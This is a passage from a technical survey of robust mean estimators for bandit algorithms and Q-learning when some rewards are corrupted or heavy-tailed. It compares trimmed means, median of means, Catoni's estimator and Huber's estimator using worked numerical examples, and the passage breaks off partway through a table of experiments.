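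In this simulation, all of an arm's false rewards lie on the same side, so the eleventh remains after trimming. It is the mildest of the eleven but is still off by 150 on average, which shifts the mean of the 60 remaining values by 2.5, more than the gap of 2. With twelve false rewards, two remain and the average shift is 6.9. The median of the same 80 rewards would be safe until about half of them were false. In the ratings test, a remaining false rating that is off by 9 would shift the mean of the 72 remaining ratings by only about 0.13, which fits the finding that setting α slightly too low did little harm there.

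The remedy is to set α above ρ. In the same example, α = 20% lowers the chance that a false reward survives trimming from 42% to 2%. The margin between α and ρ can shrink only slowly as data accumulate. By a lemma of Guan and colleagues, each of ten arms needs about 2,100 pulls before there is a 95% probability that every arm's share of false rewards will stay within five percentage points of ρ. They did not test a larger α, so it remains unclear how trimming with a margin compares with the median when outliers are huge.

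### Finding the best arm

In some applications, reliably identifying the best arm matters more than keeping regret low. A laboratory comparing drug compounds, for example, wants to find the most effective one with as few measurements as possible. Altschuler and colleagues had solved this problem for the arm with the highest median. Mukherjee and colleagues used trimmed means to find the arm with the highest mean, which is the usual goal.

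Both algorithms assume an oblivious adversary and a known upper limit on ρ. They also require a large enough gap that the best arm stays the best even if corruption shifts each mean by U, which is of order σρ√(ln(1/ρ)). Each algorithm must identify the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ. The two differ in how they choose pulls.

- The gap-based algorithm gives every arm a confidence interval. It compares the current leader with the arm whose interval overlaps the leader's the most, and pulls whichever of the two has the wider interval. It stops when no interval overlaps the leader's. It also makes sure that every arm has had at least √t pulls by round t, so that a few bad rewards can't permanently exclude the best arm.
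- The elimination algorithm is the one Altschuler and colleagues used, with trimmed means in place of medians.

Both algorithms first pull each arm (8/ρ²)·ln(1/δ) times, because the error bound for the trimmed mean doesn't hold for smaller samples. For δ = 5%, that is about 2,400 pulls per arm at ρ = 10% and about 240,000 at ρ = 1%. The number rises because the proof needs more data to guarantee that the cut-offs fall in the right place when the share to be trimmed is smaller. A designer can reduce the number of pulls by entering a larger upper limit on ρ, but the theorem then allows for a larger shift U.

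Let D_i be the gap of arm i minus 2U, and let H be the sum of 2σ²/D_i² over all arms, using the smallest D_i among the other arms for the best arm. Mukherjee and colleagues proved that as δ shrinks, any algorithm needs at least about H·ln(1/δ) pulls. Their gap-based algorithm needs at most a constant multiple of this, or of (8K/ρ²)·ln(1/δ) if that is larger. The elimination algorithm comes within logarithmic factors of the minimum.

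However, they set α to ρ/2, which trims a share ρ in total but only ρ/2 from each end. This is too little when all the outliers fall on one side. If 10% of an arm's rewards appear as +1,000, trimming 5% from the top leaves half of these outliers in place, and the estimate rises by about 56. The proof of the error bound does not account for this case. Setting α somewhat above ρ fixes the problem without changing the order of the error.

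The flaw doesn't show up in the experiments, because the researchers chose false rewards that never changed which arm was best. In the main test, four arms had normal rewards with means of 2.5, 2.3, 2 and 0.6, and ρ was 10%. The median-based algorithm of Altschuler and colleagues needed slightly fewer pulls than elimination with trimmed means, as expected for normal rewards. The gap-based algorithm beat both when its confidence intervals were narrower than the theory allows, but with the proven intervals it did worse than elimination. The test was also easier than the setting in the theory. For a standard deviation of 1, corruption at this rate can shift each arm's median by 0.14, so a worst-case adversary could hide the gap of 0.2 between the two best arms.

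Two further tests simulated normally distributed rewards around means taken from real data. One used readers' ratings of four captions from a *New Yorker* cartoon contest, and the other used measurements of how strongly four compounds inhibit a protein that matters for cancer research. The gap-based algorithm with the narrower intervals again needed the fewest pulls.

The trimmed mean's clearest advantage over the median appeared with skewed rewards. Two arms had log-normal rewards (the logarithm of the reward is normal) with means of about 4.5 and 5.9 but medians of 2.7 and 2.9. An algorithm that compares medians has to detect a difference of 0.14, while the means differ by 1.4. The trimmed mean needed fewer pulls than the median. Log-normal rewards are not sub-Gaussian, so the error bound doesn't cover this test.

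### Cut-offs from separate data

Recent work on Q-learning builds a margin into the estimator itself. Q-learning extends the bandit problem to settings where actions also change the state, such as a robot's position in a grid. It keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward of each action in each state, and each state-action pair collects rewards much as an arm does.

*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) estimates the average reward of each state-action pair with a trimmed mean from *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019). This estimator splits the rewards into two halves, using the first only to set a lower and an upper cut-off and the second to compute the average. In an ordinary trimmed mean, every reward affects both the cut-offs and the average, which makes the error hard to analyse. Splitting the rewards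 allows the analysis to treat the cut-offs as fixed numbers when averaging the second half, where the clean rewards are still independent draws.

A later version, which Maity and Mitra (2026) describe in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, clips rewards beyond the cut-offs to the nearest one instead of dropping them. For M rewards and a failure probability δ, it places the cut-offs so that each end of the first half holds a share

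12ρ + 152·ln(8/δ)/M.

The trimmed share is far more than ρ because it allows for random variation in both the number of false rewards and the cut-offs. For ρ = 1%, δ = 5% and 10,000 rewards, it is about 20% at each end. The share must be below one half to keep the lower cut-off below the upper one, so the formula needs more than 2,000 rewards at ρ = 1% and doesn't work above ρ ≈ 4%. A bandit algorithm that used the formula as written would have to pull every inferior arm thousands of times.

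In return, the estimator requires only that clean rewards have a finite variance σ². With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most a constant times

σ(√ρ + √(ln(8/δ)/M)).

At ρ = 1%, √ρ is 0.1, while the sub-Gaussian term ρ√(ln(1/ρ)) is about 0.02. Maity and Mitra proved in the 2025 paper that Q-learning cannot avoid an error of order √ρ when only a finite variance is known.

The bound can still occasionally fail, and in Q-learning one wild estimate would spread through the table because each entry depends on others. The 2025 algorithm therefore ignores all reward estimates during a first phase and afterwards replaces any implausibly large one with 0. The 2026 algorithm clips such estimates and updates the table only once per batch of data, when there are enough rewards for every pair. Its guarantee, unlike the earlier one, does not weaken if the data rarely include some pair. Maity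 and Mitra's *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) extends the approach to many learners that report to a central server, using trimming to limit the influence of those that send false reports.

A test of the 2026 batch algorithm used a grid with 100 states and 40 actions. False rewards were −1,000,000, while true average rewards were at most 10, and some of the observed next states were also false. At attack rates between 0.1% and 1%, ordinary Q-learning ended up far from the correct values, while the batch algorithm stayed close to them. The batch algorithm also stayed close at an attack rate of 20%, five times the highest rate for which its formula gives usable cut-offs.

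## Catoni's estimator and others made for heavy tails

With skewed rewards, a trimmed mean remains biased no matter how much data the algorithm collects. Bubeck and colleagues studied three estimators whose limits on extreme rewards loosen as an arm is pulled more often. This loosening lets all three converge to the true mean on clean data, but it also makes them fail when a constant share of the rewards is false.

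### Robust UCB

The sample mean is a poor estimate for heavy-tailed rewards even without corruption. If the designer knows only that the variance is at most v, the best general bound on the sample mean's error after n pulls, with failure probability δ, is of order √(v/(δn)). Bubeck and colleagues give a distribution with one rare, large reward that attains this order. For sub-Gaussian rewards, the error grows only like √ln(1/δ) as δ shrinks. The difference matters for UCB, which has to reduce δ as the rounds pass. With v = 1, 1,000 pulls and δ = 10⁻⁶, Bubeck and colleagues' bound for the sample mean is 55, while the bound for normal rewards is 0.17.

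Their algorithm, Robust UCB, keeps the structure of UCB and swaps the estimator. Any estimator qualifies if, for some constant c, its error in either direction exceeds

v^(1/p) · (c ln(1/δ) / n)^((p−1)/p)

with probability at most δ. Here p is the order of the highest finite moment, as in the heavy-tail assumption above, and v is a bound on that moment. In round t the algorithm sets δ = t⁻² and pulls the arm with the largest sum of estimate and error bound. When the variance is finite (p = 2), the bonus is √(2cv ln t / n), which falls to half the gap Δ after 8cv ln T / Δ² pulls.

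For p = 2, the constants in the published regret bounds are a quarter of those used below. The published proof assumes the bonus is half the gap at a pull count where it can still equal the whole gap, so as written it supports only the larger constants.

### The truncated mean

The simplest of the three estimators replaces every reward beyond a cut-off with 0 and averages the results. For p = 2, the cut-off for an arm's s-th reward is √(us / ln(1/δ)), where u is a known bound on E[X²]. With u = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the cut-off is 2.7 for the 100th reward and 8.5 for the 1,000th.

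The rising cut-off balances two errors. Genuine rewards beyond a cut-off B contribute at most u/B to the mean, so less is lost as B rises. But raising B also lets in larger rewards, which make the average vary more. If B grows like √n, both errors shrink like 1/√n.

The weakness is that the cut-offs are centred on zero and u bounds the raw moment, not the variance. Adding 100 to every reward doesn't change which arm is best, but if the rewards had mean 0 and variance 1, it raises u from 1 to 10,001 and makes the bonus about 100 times as wide.

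### Median of means

The median-of-means estimator splits an arm's n rewards into k equal blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the averages. The ranking algorithm for clicks described earlier instead averages the medians of small blocks. Bubeck and colleagues use about 8 ln(1/δ) + 1 blocks, which is 111 in round 1,000, but never more than n/2.

By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of N rewards is unlikely to miss the mean by more than a few times √(v/N). The error bound is wide enough that each block's average misses by more than the bound with probability at most 1/4. The median of these averages misses by that much only if at least half of the k blocks do, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of this is at most e^(−k/8), which shrinks exponentially as k grows.

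Computing the estimate doesn't require knowing any moment, and shifting all rewards by a constant shifts the estimate by the same constant. But the UCB bonus still depends on the moment bound v. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Heavy Tailed Rewards*, criticise Robust UCB for this because designers rarely know v.

### Catoni's estimator

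The third estimator comes from Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*. The sample mean is the number θ at which the deviations X_i − θ add up to zero. Catoni's estimate is the θ at which a compressed version of the deviations adds up to zero:

ψ(β(X_1 − θ)) + … + ψ(β(X_n − θ)) = 0.

In its widest form, the function ψ is

ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0, and ψ(x) = −ln(1 − x + x²/2) for x < 0.

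Near zero, ψ(x) is almost equal to x (ψ(0.1) is about 0.1), so ordinary rewards count nearly as they do in the sample mean. Further out it grows like a logarithm, so ψ(10) is 4.1 and ψ(1,000) is only 13.1. The scale β sets where this compression starts, roughly 1/β from the estimate. The left side falls steadily as θ rises, so bisection can find the solution.

The form of ψ comes from the proof of the sub-Gaussian bound, which needs the average of e^(λX) to be finite. For heavy tails it often isn't. But e^ψ(x) is at most 1 + x + x²/2, the first three terms of the series for e^x, and the average of those terms depends only on the mean and the variance. The usual argument with Markov's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate overshoots the true mean by no more than about

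βv/2 + ln(1/δ) / (nβ).

The first term is the price of compressing genuine rewards, and the second is ordinary sampling error. They are equal, and their sum is smallest, at β = √(2 ln(1/δ) / (nv)). The sum is then √(2v ln(1/δ) / n), exactly the bound for the sample mean of normal rewards with variance v. Including the small terms left out here, Catoni's bound is

√(2v ln(1/δ) / (n − 2 ln(1/δ))).

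For 1,000 pulls and δ = 10⁻⁶, Catoni's bound is 1.4% wider than the Gaussian bound, and it holds for every distribution with variance at most v.

The best β shrinks like 1/√n. More data reduce the sampling error, so the estimator can compress less, and it approaches the sample mean as n grows. In simulations with mixtures of two or three normal distributions and 100 to 2,000 rewards, Catoni's estimator gave confidence intervals up to 25% narrower than the sample mean's, or slightly more.

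The guarantee fails for small samples, so the UCB version pulls any arm with fewer than 8 ln t pulls. This forced exploration amounts to 56 pulls per arm by round 1,000 and 111 by round 1 million. An arm with n ≥ 8 ln t pulls gets a bonus of √(8v ln t / n). Ordinary UCB has the same bonus for sub-Gaussian rewards with σ² = v, but here v only has to bound the variance.

The table compares the three for finite variance. Each pull count is how many pulls it takes for an inferior arm's bonus to fall to half its gap.

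| Estimator | Known in advance | Bonus in round t | Pulls of an inferior arm | Cost of an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated mean | u, a bound on E[X²] | √(32u ln t / n) | 128u ln T / Δ² | constant time and memory |
| Median of means | v, for the bonus only | about √(384v ln t / n) | 1,536v ln T / Δ² | time of order ln ln t, memory of order ln t |
| Catoni's estimator | v, a bound on the variance | √(8v ln t / n) | 32v ln T / Δ² | memory grows with n |

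When the gap and variance are both 1 and there are a million rounds, Catoni's estimator needs about 440 pulls of an inferior arm, while median of means needs about 21,000. But with Catoni's estimator, the algorithm has to store every reward and solve the equation again after each pull. The truncated mean needs only constant memory and constant time per pull, assuming the algorithm decides once, when a reward arrives, whether to keep it.

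### When the variance is unknown

Catoni also gave a version for an unknown variance. It computes a confidence interval for each of several guesses at v, then takes the middle of the smallest interval that overlaps all the larger ones. The estimate is nearly as accurate as it would be with the right v. But a valid confidence interval requires some bound on the variance, so this version doesn't provide a UCB bonus.

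Lee and colleagues avoid the bonus. Their estimator for p = 2 is

(c/√n) · [ψ(X_1 / (c√n)) + … + ψ(X_n / (c√n))],

with any constant c > 0. It uses no moment bound and needs no equation solving, though its error bound is wider than Catoni's for small δ. The algorithm adds a random number to each arm's estimate, scaled by c/√n, and pulls the arm with the highest total. It has to know p, but not v.

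Bubeck and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee worst-case regret below order K^(1−1/p)·T^(1/p) over all gaps. Robust UCB exceeds this bound by a factor of (ln T)^(1−1/p), which is about 3.7 for finite variance and a million rounds. Lee and colleagues showed that no tighter proof could remove this factor from Robust UCB's regret bound. Their own algorithm avoids the factor, so its worst-case regret grows more slowly.

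### Catoni's estimator in contextual bandits

In a contextual bandit, the algorithm sees a description of the available actions in each round and learns a function that predicts their rewards. *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the true reward function belongs to a known class, and that the noise has mean zero and never exceeds a known range R. Regret bounds for general function classes typically include a term proportional to R, which is needlessly large if large rewards are rare. If one visit in a million produces a sale worth 1,000 and the rest produce nothing, the reward has a range of 1,000 but a variance of about 1.

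Catoni-OFUL, an algorithm for known variances, keeps a set of functions that fit the data well and picks the action with the highest reward predicted by any of them. It compares two candidate functions by the difference between their squared errors, which splits into a part that depends only on the functions and a part that contains the noisy rewards. The algorithm estimates the noisy part with Catoni's estimator and gives less weight to rounds with a high variance.

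The regret is of order

√(d ln N · Σ_t σ_t²) + d ln N,

up to factors logarithmic in T and R. Here σ_t² is the variance of the reward in round t, d measures how much exploration the function class requires, and N counts the functions needed to approximate the whole class. The range of 1,000 therefore enters only through ln 1,000, about 7. Ye and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid a term of order √(Σ_t σ_t²).

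A second algorithm, VACB, handles unknown variances, but it has a larger factor d in its main regret term and depends on the rewards' fourth moment. Fitting the functions in Catoni-OFUL requires solving a minimisation and a maximisation at once, which can be hard, so a variant instead draws its estimate from a set of acceptable candidates.

In the title, "robust" refers only to genuine rewards. If 1% of rewards had a false 1,000 added, the noise would average 10 instead of zero, so the theorem would not apply.

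### One outlier and many

A single false reward has little effect on Catoni's estimate. Suppose an arm has mean 0, variance 1 and 1,000 pulls, with δ = 1/n², as Robust UCB sets it for an arm that gets nearly all the pulls. One false reward of 1,000 moves the sample mean by 1 and Catoni's estimate by 0.06. A false reward of a million moves the sample mean by 1,000 and Catoni's estimate by 0.14.

It also protects the best arm in the earlier example, where the tenth reward appeared as −1,000. By round 1,000, the forced pulls have given that arm at least 56 rewards. With 55 rewards of 1 and one of −1,000, its Catoni estimate (with v = 1) is 0.57, still above the other arm's 0.

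Catoni's estimator has a breakdown point of 1/n, the same as the mean, because its logarithm has no upper limit. But with 1,000 pulls, a single false reward would have to be about 10^36 to move the estimate by 1.

A constant share of false rewards is a different problem. If 5% of the same arm's rewards come out 1,000 too high, the estimate at n = 1,000 can be calculated in four steps.

1. With ln(1/δ) = 2 ln 1,000 = 13.8, the scale β is 0.164.
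2. Each false reward lies about 997 above the estimate and contributes ψ(163.4) = 9.51 to the sum, so the 50 false rewards contribute about 476.
3. The 950 clean rewards have to cancel this, so each must contribute about −0.50.
4. Since ψ(0.516) = 0.50, the estimate lies 0.516 / 0.164 = 3.15 above the clean mean. The spread of the clean rewards raises this to about 3.2.

At n = 100,000, β falls to 0.0215. A false reward contributes only 5.51, so each clean reward has to contribute −0.29, which means x = 0.293. But dividing by the smaller β gives an error of 0.293 / 0.0215, or about 13.7, which is four times the error at n = 1,000.

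In general the error is roughly ψ(1,000β)/β times the ratio of false to clean rewards. As n grows, 1/β grows like √n while ψ(1,000β) falls only slowly, so the error grows until 1/β is far larger than 1,000. The estimate is then the sample mean, which is off by 50. The table gives approximate errors, again with δ = 1/n². The ordinary median would be off by 0.07 at every sample size.

| Pulls of the arm | Error of Catoni's estimator | Bonus in Catoni's UCB | Error of median of means |
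|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.61 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.24 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 6.7 | 0.09 | 45 |
| 100,000 | 13.7 | 0.03 | 50 |
| 1 million | 25 | 0.01 | 50 |

The bonus meanwhile shrinks, so the confidence interval narrows as the estimate gets worse. If two arms' true means differ by 1, and the adversary lowers 5% of the best arm's rewards by 1,000 but leaves the other arm alone, a rough calculation suggests that the UCB version pulls the best arm only a few hundred times in a million rounds. That fits the linear regret Guan and colleagues measured for it.

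Median of means fails more abruptly. A single false reward spoils only one of 111 blocks and barely changes the estimate. At ρ = 5%, however, a block of N rewards contains no false rewards with probability 0.95^N, which is 51% for N = 13 and 49% for N = 14. Robust UCB increases the number of blocks only logarithmically, so the blocks grow, reaching 14 rewards at about 1,700 pulls. Around that point most blocks contain a false reward, and the estimate jumps from below 1 to about 70, because one error of 1,000 shifts an average of 14 rewards by 71. By 100,000 pulls each block has 540 rewards, 27 of them false on average, and the median of the block means is no better than the sample mean.

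An adversary who knows the truncated mean's cut-offs can shift its estimate by placing each false reward just below them, although the estimator looks safest in this example because it rejects a reward of 1,000 until the arm has had about 35 million pulls. With 5% of rewards false, the shift is about 0.3 at 1,000 pulls and 2.2 at 100,000. Lee and colleagues' estimator has the same problem because it compresses rewards on a scale of c√n. With c = 1 and the original errors of 1,000, it would be off by 35 at 100,000 pulls.

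None of this contradicts Catoni's theorem, which assumes that all rewards come from the distribution whose mean is being estimated. Catoni warned that the question "should not be confused with robust statistics", where the truncation level depends on the amount of contamination rather than the sample size. Cherapanamjeri and Lee (2024) proved in *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* that any estimator robust to adversarial corruption also handles heavy tails when the data are independent draws, but that estimators that handle heavy tails can fail badly under adversarial corruption when the mean has many dimensions.

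### Tuning to a known share of false rewards

Both Catoni's estimator and median of means can tolerate a constant share ρ of false rewards if the designer knows an upper bound on ρ and stops relaxing the estimator beyond a certain point.

For median of means, this requires short blocks. De Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, assume that an adversary inspects all n rewards and then changes up to ρn of them. Each change can spoil one block, so the number of blocks must exceed 2ρn to keep a clean majority. Their rule uses up to 2.5ρn blocks once n is large, and works for ρ up to 40%. Its error is of the same order as that of the trimmed mean with separate cut-offs, including the term σ√ρ, which more data can't remove. No estimator can achieve a better order if the rewards are assumed only to have finite variance.

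At ρ = 5%, using 2.5ρn blocks puts eight rewards in each block. In the example above, the error then stops growing and settles at about 0.24. Short blocks bring back some of the median's problem with skewed rewards. For headline A, whose reading times are exponential with a mean of 2.0 minutes, the median of averages of eight is about 1.92 on clean data, so A still ranks above headline B at 1.7. For the adverts with click rates of 2% and 5%, most blocks of eight contain no clicks, so both estimates are 0.

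Catoni's estimator needs two changes to handle corrupted rewards. *Minimax M-estimation under Adversarial Corruption* (Bhatt, Fang and colleagues, 2022) first replaces the logarithm with a bounded ψ, which Catoni had already listed as the narrowest permissible choice. This ψ levels off at ln 2 for x ≥ 1 and at −ln 2 for x ≤ −1, so a false reward of a million counts no more than a moderately large one. The bounded ψ alone isn't enough, because with the usual shrinking scale the error in the 5% example would grow from about 0.2 at 1,000 pulls to 1.7 at 100,000.

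So they also stop the scale from shrinking to zero. An adversary who changes a share ρ of the rewards can alter the average value of ψ by at most 2ρ ln 2, which moves the estimate by up to about 2ρ ln 2 / β, however large n is. Balancing this shift against the compression error βv/2 gives β = √(4ρ ln 2 / v) for large n. At ρ = 5% and v = 1, β is 0.37, so every reward more than about 2.7 standard deviations from the estimate counts the same. The error in the example settles at about 0.1, and the theorem guarantees that no adversary can push it above 0.43 in the long run.

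The method works for ρ up to 36% when the variance is finite. The limit falls as the tails get heavier, to 26% when moments are finite only up to order 1.5 and to 16% at order 1.1, because genuine extremes become harder to tell from false ones.

Bhatt and colleagues used Catoni's estimator to find the arm with the highest mean. Their algorithm drops arms in phases and solves Catoni's equation only at the end of each phase, because doing so after every pull proved extremely slow. In tests with normally distributed clean rewards and several kinds of false rewards, it needed fewer pulls, averaged over 50 runs, than Mukherjee and colleagues' elimination algorithm, which uses trimmed means. The size of the advantage is uncertain because some details of the rival algorithm's implementation were unclear, and Bhatt and colleagues had to tune it themselves.

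A UCB algorithm needs confidence intervals that stay valid as data arrive. In *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences*, Wang and Ramdas (2023) used the same bounded ψ to build intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously, given known limits on the variance and on ρ. They tested a constant scale β and three that varied with the reward's index i, in proportion to i^(−0.5), i^(−0.25) and i^0.25. One in nine rewards was false, drawn from an extremely heavy-tailed distribution centred on 1,000, and the rest were normal with a standard deviation of 3. Only the constant scale, 0.5√ρ/σ, kept the interval's width bounded.

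Wang and Ramdas proved that this width is at most 28σ√ρ with high probability once there are enough data, while no valid interval can always be narrower than σ√ρ. In their simulations, the intervals were much tighter than the bound with the factor of 28. They name bandits as an application but did not test a bandit algorithm.

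## Huber's estimator

Peter Huber's 1964 estimator limits the influence of every single reward, and its threshold can stay fixed as data accumulate. Both features help against a constant share of false rewards, and Catoni's estimator lacks them. Basu and colleagues used Huber's estimator to build HuberUCB, a bandit algorithm for rewards that are both heavy-tailed and contaminated.

Huber's estimate is the number θ that solves

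ψ(X_1 − θ) + … + ψ(X_n − θ) = 0,

where ψ(x) = x for x between −β and β, ψ(x) = β above that range and ψ(x) = −β below it. A reward within β of the estimate counts in full, and a more distant one counts as if it were exactly β away. (In Catoni's estimator a large β means strong compression. Here it means weak compression, because β itself is the threshold.) The same θ minimises the sum of the *Huber losses* of the deviations, where the loss of a deviation x is x²/2 up to β and β|x| − β²/2 beyond it.

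Take the five reading times from the first section, with 480 in place of the largest:

1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.3, 480.

Let β = 1 and assume that only the 480 lies more than a minute from the estimate. It contributes 1 to the sum, and the other four times contribute 7.1 − 4θ. The sum is zero at θ = 8.1/4 = 2.025. All four genuine times lie within a minute of 2.025, so the assumption holds. Replacing the 480 with a million would give the same estimate.

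| β | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.00 (the median) |
| 1 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 4.28 |
| 100 | 26.78 |
| 400 | 97.42 (the mean) |

Huber's estimator is close to the median when β is very small, because nearly every reward then adds either +β or −β to the sum, and it equals the sample mean when β is large enough that every reward's deviation counts in full.

### Why β must stay fixed

Suppose a share ρ of an arm's rewards are outliers far above the rest. Each adds β to the sum of clipped deviations, and the deviations of the clean rewards must offset it. If β is large enough that few clean rewards are clipped, the estimate shifts upward by about ρβ/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 5% and β = 4σ, the shift is 0.21σ, regardless of the number of rewards or the size of the outliers.

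For heavy tails without corruption, *Adaptive Huber Regression* (Sun, Zhou and Fan, 2017) raises the threshold β in proportion to √n when the variance is finite, because a fixed threshold leaves a permanent bias if the noise is skewed. This rule fails when 5% of rewards are corrupted (ρ = 5%). With β = σ√n, false rewards beyond the threshold shift the estimate by about 0.5σ after 100 pulls, 5σ after 10,000 and 50σ after a million. Basu and colleagues therefore keep β bounded.

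### The error bound

Write H for the value to which the estimate converges on clean data, w for the probability that a clean reward lies within β/2 of its mean, and L for ln(1/δ). Basu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − 5δ, the estimate differs from H by at most

[σ√(2L/n) + βL/(3n) + 2βκ√(L/n) + 2βρ] / (w − √(L/(2n)) − ρ),

where κ = √((1 − 2ρ) / ln((1 − ρ)/ρ)), which is 0.55 at ρ = 5%. The bound requires a finite variance σ², β > 4σ, w > 5ρ, and a δ that is not too small for the number of pulls. The table gives each part for normal rewards with σ = 1, β = 4, ρ = 5% and δ = 10⁻⁶.

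| Part of the bound | 1,000 pulls | 100,000 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| σ√(2L/n), ordinary sampling noise | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| βL/(3n), a correction for rare large deviations | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 2βκ√(L/n), chance variation in the number of false rewards | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| 2βρ, the false rewards expected on average | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Denominator | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Whole bound | 1.35 | 0.52 |

The first term is the error bound for the mean of normal rewards. The fourth term never shrinks. It allows for the false rewards, which replace a share ρ of the clean ones and can each change a contribution from −β to β, a difference of 2β. This allowance is about twice as large as necessary, because the clean rewards that are replaced contribute about zero on average. In the example above, the false rewards shift the estimate by only 0.21.

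The denominator converts an error in the sum into an error in θ. When θ rises slightly, only the contributions of rewards within β of it fall, so the sum responds more weakly if fewer rewards are that close. The denominator subtracts ρ because the false rewards may all lie outside that range. In the long run the bound is 2βρ/(w − ρ), so it grows faster than ρ. Tripling ρ from 5% to 15% raises the bound from 0.44 to 1.49.

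### Skewed rewards

For symmetric rewards, H equals the mean. For skewed ones it lies between the median and the mean when the skew is as simple as in the exponential distribution. Mathieu (2021), in *Concentration study of M-estimators using the influence function*, bounded the distance between H and the mean by

2·E[|X − μ|^q] / ((q − 1)β^(q−1))

for any order q ≥ 2 at which the moment is finite, provided β is large enough. With q = 2 this is 2σ²/β.

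Headline A's exponential reading times have a mean and standard deviation of 2.0 minutes, while B's mean is 1.7. With β = σ, A's estimate tends to 1.68, so B wrongly ranks first. With β = 1.5σ it tends to 1.82, and with β = 4σ to 1.99. The guaranteed bound on the bias at β = 4σ is one minute, about 70 times the actual bias.

A larger β costs robustness, though. At β = 4σ, which is 8 minutes here, 5% of false times far above the rest would raise A's estimate by 0.42 minutes, more than the gap of 0.3. Mathieu's choice of β for a finite variance weighs the two errors against each other:

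β² = 2σ² / (4ρ + c·ln(1/δ)/n),

with c a numerical constant. If ρ is zero, β grows like √n. Otherwise it levels off at σ/√(2ρ), which is 7.1σ at ρ = 1% and 4.1σ at ρ = 3%. The error that remains is of order σ√ρ. For symmetric rewards there is no bias to weigh, so β can stay at a small multiple of the rewards' mean absolute deviation, and the remaining error is proportional to ρ.

### HuberUCB

HuberUCB gives arm i the index

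estimate + error bound with δ = 1/t² + b_i,

where b_i is a limit on the bias, equal to 0 for symmetric rewards and 2σ_i²/β_i otherwise. Each arm has its own threshold β_i. If the arm has had fewer than m·ln t pulls, the bonus is infinite, and the algorithm pulls that arm before any other. The factor m is

m = 0.77·(1 + 2√2·max(κ, 0.45))² / (w − 5ρ)².

Huber's estimator needs the forced pulls for the same reason the median does. If an arm's only two rewards are 1 and −1,000 and β is 1, every number from −999 to 0 solves the equation. So the error bound doesn't hold for δ below roughly e^(−n), and an arm needs m·ln t pulls before δ can be set to 1/t².

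For normal rewards and β = 4σ, the rule requires about 34 pulls of each arm by round 1,000 at ρ = 1%, and about 70 at ρ = 5%. If the designer knows only the variance, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only w ≥ 3/4. With that bound and ρ = 10%, the algorithm needs 620 pulls of each arm by round 1,000, so with two arms it would still be exploring.

The regret guarantee needs β_i ≥ 4σ_i and w > 5ρ, which limits ρ to less than 1/5. The gap also has to be large enough that

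D_i = (Δ_i − 2b_i)(w − ρ) − 8β_iρ

is positive. D_i plays the part of the gap in the analysis. Unless Δ_i is many times σ_i, the expected number of pulls of an inferior arm is then at most

(50/9)·(√2 + 2κβ_i/σ_i)²·σ_i² ln T / D_i² + 10 ln T + 10,

or a similar multiple of ln T if the forced pulls require more. Regret is therefore logarithmic in T, which Agrawal and colleagues describe as within a constant factor of the lower bound.

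The constants in the bound are large. With normal rewards, Δ = σ = 1, β = 4 and ρ = 1%, D is 0.62 and the bound is about 5,300 pulls of the inferior arm in a million rounds. The Catoni version of Robust UCB needs about 440 on clean data. At ρ = 5% the theorem covers only gaps above 1.8σ, although the false rewards can shift two arms' estimates towards each other by only 0.42σ in total. For skewed rewards with β = 4σ and the general limit on the bias, the gap must exceed σ even without corruption. The gap between the two headlines is much smaller than that, at 0.3 minutes with a standard deviation of about 2 minutes.

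The designer also has to know each arm's variance and ρ. Basu and colleagues suggest estimating the variance from the median absolute deviation, but they found no comparable method for ρ. A common heuristic counts rewards far outside the middle half of the data, which can miss false rewards that lie closer in.

### SeqHuberUCB

Huber's estimate has no direct formula, so the standard method computes it by passing repeatedly through all of an arm's rewards. If the algorithm does this after every pull, the total work grows with the square of the number of rounds. For one arm with a million pulls, even a single pass after each pull would mean reading about 500 billion rewards.

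SeqHuberUCB recomputes the estimate only when the arm's pull count is a power of 2. Let H′ be the estimate from the last recomputation. In between, the algorithm uses

H′ + (sum of ψ(X − H′) over the rewards since then) / (number of all the arm's rewards within β of H′).

This update is one step of Newton's method for solving Huber's equation. The older rewards drop out of the sum because their contributions add up to zero at H′. In the reading-time example, the first four values give H′ = 1.775 for β = 1. The fifth, 480, contributes 1, and four rewards lie within β, so the update gives 1.775 + 1/4 = 2.025. This is the exact answer here because those four rewards stay within β of the estimate as it moves.

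Each new reward now takes a fixed amount of work. A million pulls require only 20 recomputations, which together read about a million rewards per pass, so the total time grows linearly with the number of pulls. The algorithm still has to store every reward.

SeqHuberUCB's error bound is wider than HuberUCB's by a factor of about 1/(w − ρ) in the long run, and Basu and colleagues put its regret bound at three to four times HuberUCB's. Its forced exploration can also last up to twice as long, because the last recomputation must have used enough rewards. SeqHuberUCB forces 128 pulls of an arm when HuberUCB forces 70.

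### The experiments

Basu and colleagues ran three simulations with three arms and 100 repetitions each. They compared their two algorithms with EXP3 and two versions of Robust UCB, one using median of means and the other using Catoni–Huber, a Huber-type estimator tuned for heavy tails.

| Clean rewards | Means | False rewards | Threshold used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 (Bernoulli) | 0.1, 0.97, 0.99 | 1 with probability 0.999, 0.999, 0.001 | 0.1σ |
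| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.1, 0.95, 1 | normal around 100, 100, −1,000 | σ |
| Pareto, finite variance | 0.15, 0.3, 0.57 | normal around 100, 100, −1,000 | 1.5σ |

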